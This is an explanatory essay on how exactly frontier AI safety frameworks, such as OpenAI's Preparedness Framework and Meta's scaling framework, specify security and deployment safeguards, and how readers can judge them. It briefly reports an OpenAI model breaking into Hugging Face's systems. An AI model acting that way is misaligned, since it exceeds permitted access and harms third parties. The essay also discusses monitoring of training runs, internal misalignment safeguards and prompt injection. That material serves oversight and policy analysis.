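# How precisely frontier AI safety frameworks specify the safeguards they require

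## What safety frameworks promise, and why the wording matters

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the best existing systems, and a company that trains them is called a frontier developer. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test these models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will put in place if it finds any. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

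Safety frameworks deal with severe risks rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that most concentrate on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. Some also cover other risks, such as NVIDIA's, which includes unlawful discrimination at scale.

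### The if-then form

Most frameworks contain a conditional promise: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. The protections are called safeguards, a general word for any measure that lowers the risk from a model. The safeguard clause is the passage that sets out which safeguards the company must have at a given threshold.

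OpenAI's handling of biological and chemical risk is typical. METR, a research organisation that helped popularise safety frameworks, covers version 2 of OpenAI's framework at length in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, revised December 2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and "appropriate security controls" during development.

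The condition in this promise is more exact than the consequence. It specifies a kind of person, a task and a baseline for comparison, although somebody still has to decide what counts as meaningful help. The consequence mainly specifies a result. OpenAI also lists six areas of security practice that it will require at this level, including access management and auditing, but whether it may release the model depends on what "robust", "effective" and "sufficiently" mean.

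*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-step procedure. First, a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer then adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough to release the model or continue training it. To decide, the developer needs an adequacy standard, the test that the safeguards must pass. The Forum's examples are general. Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks.

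The Forum argues for the if-then form because it lets a company put off spending on heavy safeguards until it needs them, while avoiding delay once a model begins to approach a critical ability. That delay is hard to avoid if nobody has settled beforehand what the safeguards are, since the company then has to design them when it most wants to release the model.

This was hypothetical until 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). The companies acted as a precaution, without having established that the models could provide such help.

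Not every framework follows this if-then pattern, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. The required response also varies, as a summary table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, lists measures such as real-time monitoring and prompt filtering. Naver, a Korean company, will not deploy a system that it rates as high risk. NVIDIA, at the second-highest of its five risk scores, calls for a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit leader. NVIDIA's requirement is easy to verify, but it is a procedure, and confirming that the leader signed does not reveal how NVIDIA protects the model.

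### Security measures and deployment measures

Safeguards come in two kinds. One kind, security measures, protects a model's weights against theft or tampering. The weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. Amazon's framework, for example, mentions hardware tokens, which are small physical keys that engineers must use before accessing the systems that store the weights.

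Deployment measures protect against harm from a model in use. One example is a filter that blocks users' questions about how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Others include training the model to refuse such questions, monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, and limiting the most sensitive functions to customers whose identity the company has confirmed.

The second kind depends heavily on the first. Filters, account monitoring and identity checks all run on the developer's own systems, so they don't constrain a thief who runs stolen weights on other machines. Refusal training does change the weights themselves, but a thief can remove its effect with further training. Evidence on how easily this works comes from models with openly published weights. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed the effect by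 retraining on fewer than 100 examples. They mention that keeping the harmful material out of the training data seems harder to undo. A thief can recover less from a model that never learned the material.

Developers acknowledge that safeguards such as filters depend on keeping the model secure. Magic, a small company working on AI for programming, writes in its policy that refusal training and output monitoring generally work only while the weights remain securely in its possession, and Microsoft calls securing its models the first priority of its framework. Filters can wait until the day of release, but security measures have to be ready during training because thieves can take an unreleased model. If a framework is precise about filters but vague about preventing theft, readers should treat its whole promise as vague.

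### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI with a trial version in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic in July 2024.

Ahead of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected ideas for what a good policy might contain. Two of them bear directly on wording. Developers could define their thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. They could also commit in advance to specific mitigations (roughly, safeguards) at each threshold, and then reassess the remaining risk. The government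 did not require developers to adopt any of these ideas, and it acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for a fixed set of observations to catch every risk.

The text that most frameworks answer to came in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary undertaking whose wording is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI governance documents. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. On safeguards they undertook to:

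- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it;
- explain how they would identify and implement mitigations to keep risks within those thresholds, including robust security controls for unreleased weights;
- develop or deploy further only if they assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in the extreme not at all;
- keep checking whether their mitigations were adequate, and add more where necessary.

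The second undertaking is weaker than the British menu of seven months earlier. A signatory has to explain how it will identify its mitigations, but it can do so by describing a decision process without naming any measures. Under the third undertaking, the company itself judges the residual risk.

The commitments also treat thresholds and safeguards differently. Their closing definitions include the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but no equivalent line covers safeguards. A company that defines its thresholds purely by what a model can do can therefore meet this requirement even if the safeguards it promises are described in terms nobody can test. The line arguably covers safeguards indirectly when a company defines its thresholds by the safeguards it has implemented or by an estimate of risk, because nobody could check such a threshold without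 examining the safeguards. The same paragraph allows companies to define thresholds in these ways but doesn't require it.

Signatories may withhold details from publication if they would increase risk, or if they would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. This exception is particularly reasonable for security measures, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker.

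Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 twelve had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as failing to honour the commitment. However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that, of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

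Companies have kept revising their frameworks since then. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Several large developers issued fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still describes these fuller frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because some lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

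### Could two outsiders agree?

Could two people who know the field well, but have no access to the developer's internal documents, agree from the published text alone on what the developer must build? Given the facts about what it did build, could they agree on whether it had done what it promised?

In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Microsoft promises that models with a high risk score will have security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and it lists encrypting the model's weights as an example. Two readers would ask for the same evidence of encryption, and an auditor with access could probably check it in an afternoon. But they may disagree about what "most cybercrime groups" means. One may think of the many gangs that rely on stolen passwords and well-known software flaws, while the other may ask whether the phrase includes the small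 number of well-funded groups that do the most damage. They would design different defences, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either misreading a word. Because Microsoft lists encryption as an example, a third reader could argue that the company may leave it out and protect the weights in some other way.

The closest test of this question is a study by the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, each with a checklist. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team revisited its judgements until few disagreements remained. But they warn that reasonable evaluators might differ over whether a passage meets a checklist item, especially where the language is ambiguous. Evaluators without a shared rubric or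 time to confer would presumably agree less often. They conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, and to tell afterwards whether it kept its promises.

There is a serious case for loose wording, because frameworks have to cover abilities that no model yet has. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that AI security is an active area of research, and it expects the concrete measures at each level of security to change substantially. A company that wrote a detailed list of defences in 2023 might now be maintaining some that no longer help. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic under technical uncertainty, but they object that outsiders cannot examine a safeguard before the danger arrives if nobody has described it.

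A precisely worded safeguard can still be a weak one. A company's promise to protect its weights with one eight-character password would pass the two-reader test but protect almost nothing. A developer with excellent defences, meanwhile, may publish very little about them. The test covers only whether the text is specific enough for outsiders to hold the company to it, so judging the safeguards themselves takes other evidence.

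Several groups need safety frameworks to state definite requirements. A regulator has to decide whether a framework meets the law, and an auditor needs a requirement to compare the evidence with. Customers who build products on a developer's model take on some of its operational and legal risk. Employees have to turn the framework's clauses into engineering work, and those who believe the company has cut corners need a specific sentence to point to. The public depends on all of these groups because there are still few outside checks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised external audits. Some laws now refer to the frameworks too. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count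 as a violation.

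## Finding the document that states the obligation

The largest developers now publish several documents side by side, and a safeguard promised in one may be weaker in another, or missing. Before judging any wording, a reader needs to know which document the company has named as its framework under a law like California's SB 53, and which version is current. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face fines. A company may therefore be able to drop a safeguard at little legal risk if that safeguard appears only in its voluntary policy.

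These were the main documents of three large developers at the start of December 2026:

| Document | Latest known version | How the developer presents it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 (under revision) | Its own approach to the most serious risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Legal framework for California, public summary for the EU |
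| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 2026 | Voluntary policy |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | First published 19 December 2025 | Legal framework for SB 53 and other rules |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | A set of protocols, with no law named in its statement of scope |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research until models can improve themselves. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold for more dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI aims the document at disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

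OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. European readers therefore see only a summary of the text that OpenAI has to follow, and the full text may contain safeguards that the summary omits.

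When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. But the new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, whereas *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework is narrower in that it covers only models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training.

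The two documents share most of their thresholds. The governance framework's second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold for helping a novice, and its third tier repeats the Critical threshold. The cyber tiers are also very close to their counterparts. What OpenAI must do once a model reaches them is different. The Preparedness Framework gives a list of safeguards for each threshold, while the governance framework has one general clause on mitigations for every tier and every risk. For a model that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, the two compare as follows:

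| Subject | Preparedness Framework, High threshold | Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Controls that meet the High standard, which an appendix describes | "Appropriate" measures, with a list of examples that is the same for every tier |
| External release | Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard | "Appropriate" measures that bring risk down to acceptable levels |
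| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard, for large-scale internal deployment | OpenAI may approve internal use, "where applicable", if the remaining risk is acceptable |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Preparedness Framework treats misalignment separately from misuse by customers and specifies when OpenAI must guard against it inside the company. It also gives readers a standard to look up, but the appendix calls its safeguards "illustrative", so they may not settle what OpenAI must build. The governance framework gives readers only OpenAI's judgement of what is acceptable.

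The difference is larger at the top level. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At its third tier, the governance framework instead allows development to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The governance framework does, however, describe some specific security measures of its own. OpenAI says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and limits how fast authorised staff can query unreleased models. It also says it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default. An auditor could check each of these measures, but they describe what OpenAI does now, and the document doesn't say that a more dangerous model will get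 more of them.

The choice of document matters most for internal use. OpenAI applies the governance framework's risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. OpenAI doesn't say which cases. The Preparedness Framework states more clearly what OpenAI must do before thousands of its own agents start using a model with High cyber ability, but OpenAI does not present it as its legal framework.

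The governance framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. It is unclear whether this makes the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI says the detail "can be found" there, which is weaker than a promise to follow it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the one to read, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The company is rewriting the framework, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, approached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Two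 weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still measured the model against the existing thresholds and linked to the announcement of April 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for safety documentation during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to release.

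Some of OpenAI's most specific safeguards appear only in announcements. In its August post, OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

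These rules are easier to check than most of either framework, and they apply before release. But OpenAI does not promise in the post to tell the public if it relaxes them, although it promises to publish material changes to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Until OpenAI writes the monitoring rules into a framework, it is safer to read them as a description of its practice in August 2026.

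### Anthropic

Anthropic separates its voluntary commitments from its legal ones more openly. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had set out such a plan. Anthropic says it will use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

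According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts models into tiers by ability and describes how the company reduces the risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Much of this grew out of practices under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which informs Anthropic's decisions about both developing and releasing models. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, so a reader may have to look in four places for a particular safeguard.

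Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law "or otherwise differs from" it. The voluntary policy and the compliance framework may therefore each include something the other lacks.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its Responsible Scaling Policy and says the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could use a dangerous model inside the company without violating the framework.

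A single clause could refute Calvin's sweeping claim, such as one requiring Anthropic to complete a risk assessment before its staff use a new model. Anthropic's announcement of the framework doesn't mention such a clause. It mentions sabotage and loss of control, which can happen inside a company, but a framework can discuss a risk without requiring any safeguard before internal use. The announcement is only a summary, so the omission is weak evidence for the claim.

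Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin. By Mowshowitz's account, he defended both the compliance framework and recent changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. The need for flexibility explains why a company might avoid binding itself, but it doesn't contradict Calvin's description. Calvin's claim is plausible, but neither the announcement nor the reported reply proves it. Checking every mention of internal use in the compliance framework would settle whether Anthropic says it "will" do something or only that it "may".

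California's law may partly explain any gap. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Developers instead give summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Regulators may know more about internal use at Anthropic than its public framework reveals, but a confidential summary of risks does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold the company to.

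According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report from December, Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is a precise safeguard, but not necessarily an obligatory one. Abandoning the trial would breach Anthropic's framework only if the framework requires the wait.

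### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's general rules for both public release and internal use. It covers the misuse of models for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as models that greatly accelerate AI research or might undermine human control. Google also publishes reports on individual models, which can help a reader find out what it did in a particular case.

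Google describes the framework as a complement to its other AI responsibility practices. Unlike OpenAI with its governance framework, Google doesn't present the document as a legal framework for California or the EU in its statement of scope. The document could still have a legal role, since a company could use one text for both purposes, but a reader would need a separate statement from Google to know.

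Google's obligation to apply safeguards to internal use depends on the kind of danger. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires deployment measures only before external release. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing the model. If a model reaches a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployments", which can go ahead only if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. Security measures are a separate condition and apply to both further development and deployment.

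If a Google model became very good at cyberattacks but stayed below the thresholds for research and misalignment, Google's framework would require no deployment measures before the company's own staff used the model widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. The comparison is inexact because the two companies define their cyber thresholds differently, but a reader who checked only the rules for public release would miss this difference in internal safeguards.

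Google says it manages risk throughout development, but it schedules its full assessment of dangerous abilities before a new model's first external deployment. A model could therefore be used inside the company for some time before that assessment is due.

### A checklist for this step

- Collect every document in which the developer describes safeguards, including compliance frameworks, roadmaps, reports on models and announcements.
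- Record the version and date of each, save a copy, and look for later announcements of a revision or replacement.
- Find the sentence in which the developer names its legal framework, and note which law it mentions and whether the public text is complete or a summary.
- Check which models and risks each document covers, and look separately for rules on training, internal use and external release.
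- Compare the safeguard clauses for the same level of ability, and note which document makes the stronger promise.
- If a safeguard appears only in a post or a news report, treat it as a description of practice until you find it in a framework.

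## Taking a safeguard clause apart

Developers often scatter the parts of a safeguard clause across a document, with the threshold in a table, the safeguards in an appendix and the person who approves them in a section on governance. It helps to copy all the parts onto one page before judging any of them.

### Six things to look for

A reader can ask six questions of any clause:

- Trigger: what has to happen before the company owes the safeguard?
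- Object: what must the company protect?
- Requirement: what must it build or achieve?
- Standard: how good must the safeguard be, and which attackers must it stop?
- Judge: who decides that it is good enough?
- Deadline: by when must it be in place?

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) has a rule on chemical and biological weapons that touches on all six. If tests without safeguards suggest that a model has crossed the "high" threshold, Meta will not release it outside the company unless it has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards resist attack and bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". The trigger is a test result, the deadline is external release, and the requirement is a lower level of risk. The object is the public, whom Meta wants to protect from people who would use the model to make weapons. Elsewhere in the document, Meta appoints its Chief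 AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as judges.

Two readers could still disagree about whether Meta had followed this rule. The standard depends on words such as "strong" and "sufficiently robust", and the framework is inconsistent about who must approve a release. In one passage Meta lets either the Director or the Chief AI Officer do so, but in another it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. A release approved by the Director alone would satisfy the first passage but violate the second.

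A reader can mark each element of a safeguard clause as stated, partly stated or missing. An element is stated if two informed readers would understand it the same way, and partly stated if the company mentions it but leaves an important word open to interpretation.

When a safeguard standard is loose, the outcome depends on who judges whether it has been met. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta could not rule out that its Muse Wonder models crossed the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse, then assessed the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had concluded that safeguards on an earlier model reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels". Meta made both judgments about its own models. OpenAI's *People must remain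 in control of the future* argues that even shared industry standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". That is probably true, and it is a good reason for the judgment to be made by someone who gains nothing from the model's release.

### Four ways to specify a safeguard

A developer can specify a safeguard by naming a measure, setting a measurable result, laying down a process or referring to another document.

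Named measures are the easiest to recognise. Meta says it uses LlamaFirewall, a program that helps to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Meta has published the program, so outsiders can inspect the code, but only someone with access to Meta's systems can confirm that it is running there. A named measure can also be in use but ineffective. Meta's statement would still be true if it set LlamaFirewall to catch only the clumsiest attacks, or kept using it years after attackers had learned to get around it.

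Requiring a measurable result avoids this problem because the company has to show that the safeguard works. Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests for information that could support biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks. Anyone with the test, the attacks and access to the model could repeat the measurement.

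Such a target can still be too low or measure the wrong thing. A model that just meets the 40% target gives unsafe answers to 60% of requests under attack. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The true figure may be lower, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Meta chooses the attacks, although it promises to list and justify them in its reports. It also calls the figures "an illustrative example", so they may not bind the company.

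Processes produce documents that an auditor can look for. When a model becomes very capable at cyber tasks that could be used for attack or defence, Meta promises to study whether attackers or defenders gain more, to consider giving defenders special access, and to test the model again with safeguards such as rate limits. Under that passage alone, Meta could do all three and then release the model unchanged. A process is a reasonable choice when nobody yet knows which safeguard will work, provided that the company must act on certain findings.

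Finally, a company can use a standard from another document, such as the five levels of weight security defined by RAND, a research organisation. This can add a lot of detail in a few words, and outsiders can check it if the other document is public and contains requirements rather than advice. It fails if readers can't tell which document or edition the company means. For example, Meta's definition of a frontier model includes any computing threshold that "evolving standards or industry best practices" may set, but Meta doesn't name a standard that readers could look up.

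These methods work better together. A company could promise to run a particular filter, block 95% of the attacks in a published test, and repeat the test every month. The test would show if the filter was useless, and repeating it would show when attackers had learned to evade the filter.

### Meta's security sentence

In its original Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) said it would stop developing any model in its highest risk tier, "critical". A model belonged in this tier if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned form of release.

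Meta's security rule for the tier was a single sentence. Access to the model would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts", and security protections would prevent hacking or exfiltration (copying the model out of the company) "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* quotes the sentence in the same words as the archived copy.

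Meta replaced the document in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new one as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta kept the qualification about feasibility but changed most of the sentence around it. It now promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" to the weights, with oversight by the Chief AI Officer "and/or" the Director of Alignment and Risk.

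Even this version may be out of date. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says the company now releases its most capable models under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Anyone who wants to hold Meta to its current promise should start with that document. The two earlier versions compare as follows:

| Element | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly stated: the model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Partly stated: also covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
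| Object | Partly stated: Meta mentions hacking and exfiltration, but not what it is protecting | Stated: the model's weights |
| Requirement | Partly stated: a "small number" of people with access, plus unnamed protections | Partly stated: "heightened" access controls |
| Standard | Partly stated: prevent theft as far as feasible and practicable | Partly stated: the same qualification |
| Judge | Missing | Partly stated: one or both officers oversee the controls |
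| Deadline | Missing | Partly stated: elsewhere, Meta requires security measures before it considers release |

The judge counts as missing in the first version because Meta assigned release decisions to a leadership team but didn't say who would decide whether the security was good enough. The deadline in the second version is weak because thieves could steal the model before Meta considers releasing it, and because Meta could "initiate" its controls long before finishing them.

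"Technically feasible" is a defensible limit, because no company can guarantee that it will stop every attacker. "Commercially practicable" is harder to defend, because it could mean any protection that Meta can afford, only what its competitors usually spend, or only protection that wouldn't delay a product. Under the third reading, Meta would have to do less to protect its most valuable models, since delaying those would cost it the most.

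Meta also attached the qualification only to the critical tier. For the high tier, the 2025 framework limited access to a core research team and promised protections against hacking and exfiltration, with no exceptions. Read literally, the framework made a firmer promise about the less dangerous models. Meta may have reasoned that the most dangerous models would attract attackers whom nobody can reliably stop, but that would justify only the words "technically feasible".

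The new wording sharpens the contrast between the tiers. Meta promises access controls and "security protections" for the high tier but mentions only access controls for the critical tier. This may be a drafting accident, since Meta says elsewhere that strong weight security is important while it develops a potentially catastrophic model, but an auditor has to work from the written text. The rule also no longer limits access to a small number of experts, which an auditor could at least have checked by counting people.

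A version that two readers could apply in the same way might run:

> If a model scores 50% or more on the attack-planning test in Appendix A, Meta will, within 24 hours, restrict access to all copies of its weights to at most 15 named employees and disconnect the machines that hold them from every network. Meta will not train, run or release the model until an outside security firm, which Meta's board appoints, has tried for four weeks to copy a dummy file from the system meant to hold the weights and has reported in writing that it failed. The firm will start with the access of an ordinary Meta engineer. Meta will not grant exceptions on the basis of cost.

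The numbers are only examples, and security experts might choose better ones. But both readers would know which event starts the time limit, whom to count, which report to ask for and who signs it. This precision also makes the clause rigid, because Meta would have to stop work on the model for at least a month even if its engineers already knew that the defences were sound. A less strict version could keep the exception for cost and require Meta to record each protection that it rejected as too expensive, with the estimated cost. An auditor could then see how Meta had interpreted "commercially practicable".

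### Pairing each danger with a control

A precise clause can still require an arbitrary amount of protection. Nothing in the rewritten sentence explains why a score of 50% requires a four-week test rather than a longer one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the danger to the safeguard.

A developer would start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then choose two kinds of measurement. A Key Risk Indicator tracks the danger, for example by the model's score on hacking tasks. A Key Control Indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example by the success rate of measures against theft.

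The developer would set thresholds for these indicators in pairs, so that when the risk score reaches its threshold, the control score must reach a corresponding one. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

Let *p* be the yearly chance of harm from an unprotected model with a given risk score, *c* the share of that risk that safeguards remove, and *T* the highest yearly chance of harm the developer tolerates. The developer needs *p*(1 − *c*) ≤ *T*, so *c* must be at least 1 − *T*/*p*. If *p* is 40% and *T* is 10%, the safeguards must remove at least 75% of the risk. If a later model raises *p* to 80%, they must remove at least 87.5%. A developer that kept safeguards removing only 75% would then break its own rule, and anyone with the figures could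 show this.

Estimating *p* is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might work out, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. That task would then serve as a risk indicator with a real-world meaning, which most AI tests lack.

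Experts may be badly wrong about events that have never happened. If they put *p* at 40% when it was 80%, safeguards that removed 75% of the risk would leave a yearly chance of 20%, twice the tolerance. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that fully quantifying risk is difficult for now, and they would let developers describe a harm's severity in words but give its probability as a number. Even a doubtful estimate has an advantage over a word like "sufficient", because a critic can say which number is wrong and by how much.

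Meta's target of 80% on BioTIER resembles a control threshold, but Meta doesn't derive it from a stated tolerance, so readers can't tell why 80% is enough. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Until a regulator does the same for AI, Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own tolerance openly.

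### Requests and demands

Another method classifies provisions by how strongly they push people to act. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, take it from affordance theory, the study of what objects make possible for the people who use them. They sort provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request, demand, discourage or refuse an action. They also consider whom each provision affects, looking separately at OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee.

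One analysis of OpenAI's framework concludes that it requests tests for a small minority of AI risks but does not require any. The analysis also finds that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

Asking whom a provision affects is the most useful part of the method. OpenAI says its leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". This provision gives the chief executive discretion and denies the group a veto, and someone reading the framework only for its safeguards could easily miss both effects.

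The finding that OpenAI demands nothing is less secure, because it rests partly on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". If that ruled out a demand, no voluntary framework could contain one, however strict its wording. A promise to stop all development would then rank no higher than a promise to run some tests, and the label "demand" would be useless for comparing clauses.

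Coggins and colleagues don't apply the argument consistently either. They say OpenAI's framework "refuses" the advisory group any power to block the leadership, and they treat "refuse" as equal in strength to "demand", since people cannot work around either. If a PDF can refuse something, then it can also demand something. Some of their other labels are debatable too. They say that OpenAI encourages the release of "Medium" models by dropping that category from its framework, but this seems only to allow their release.

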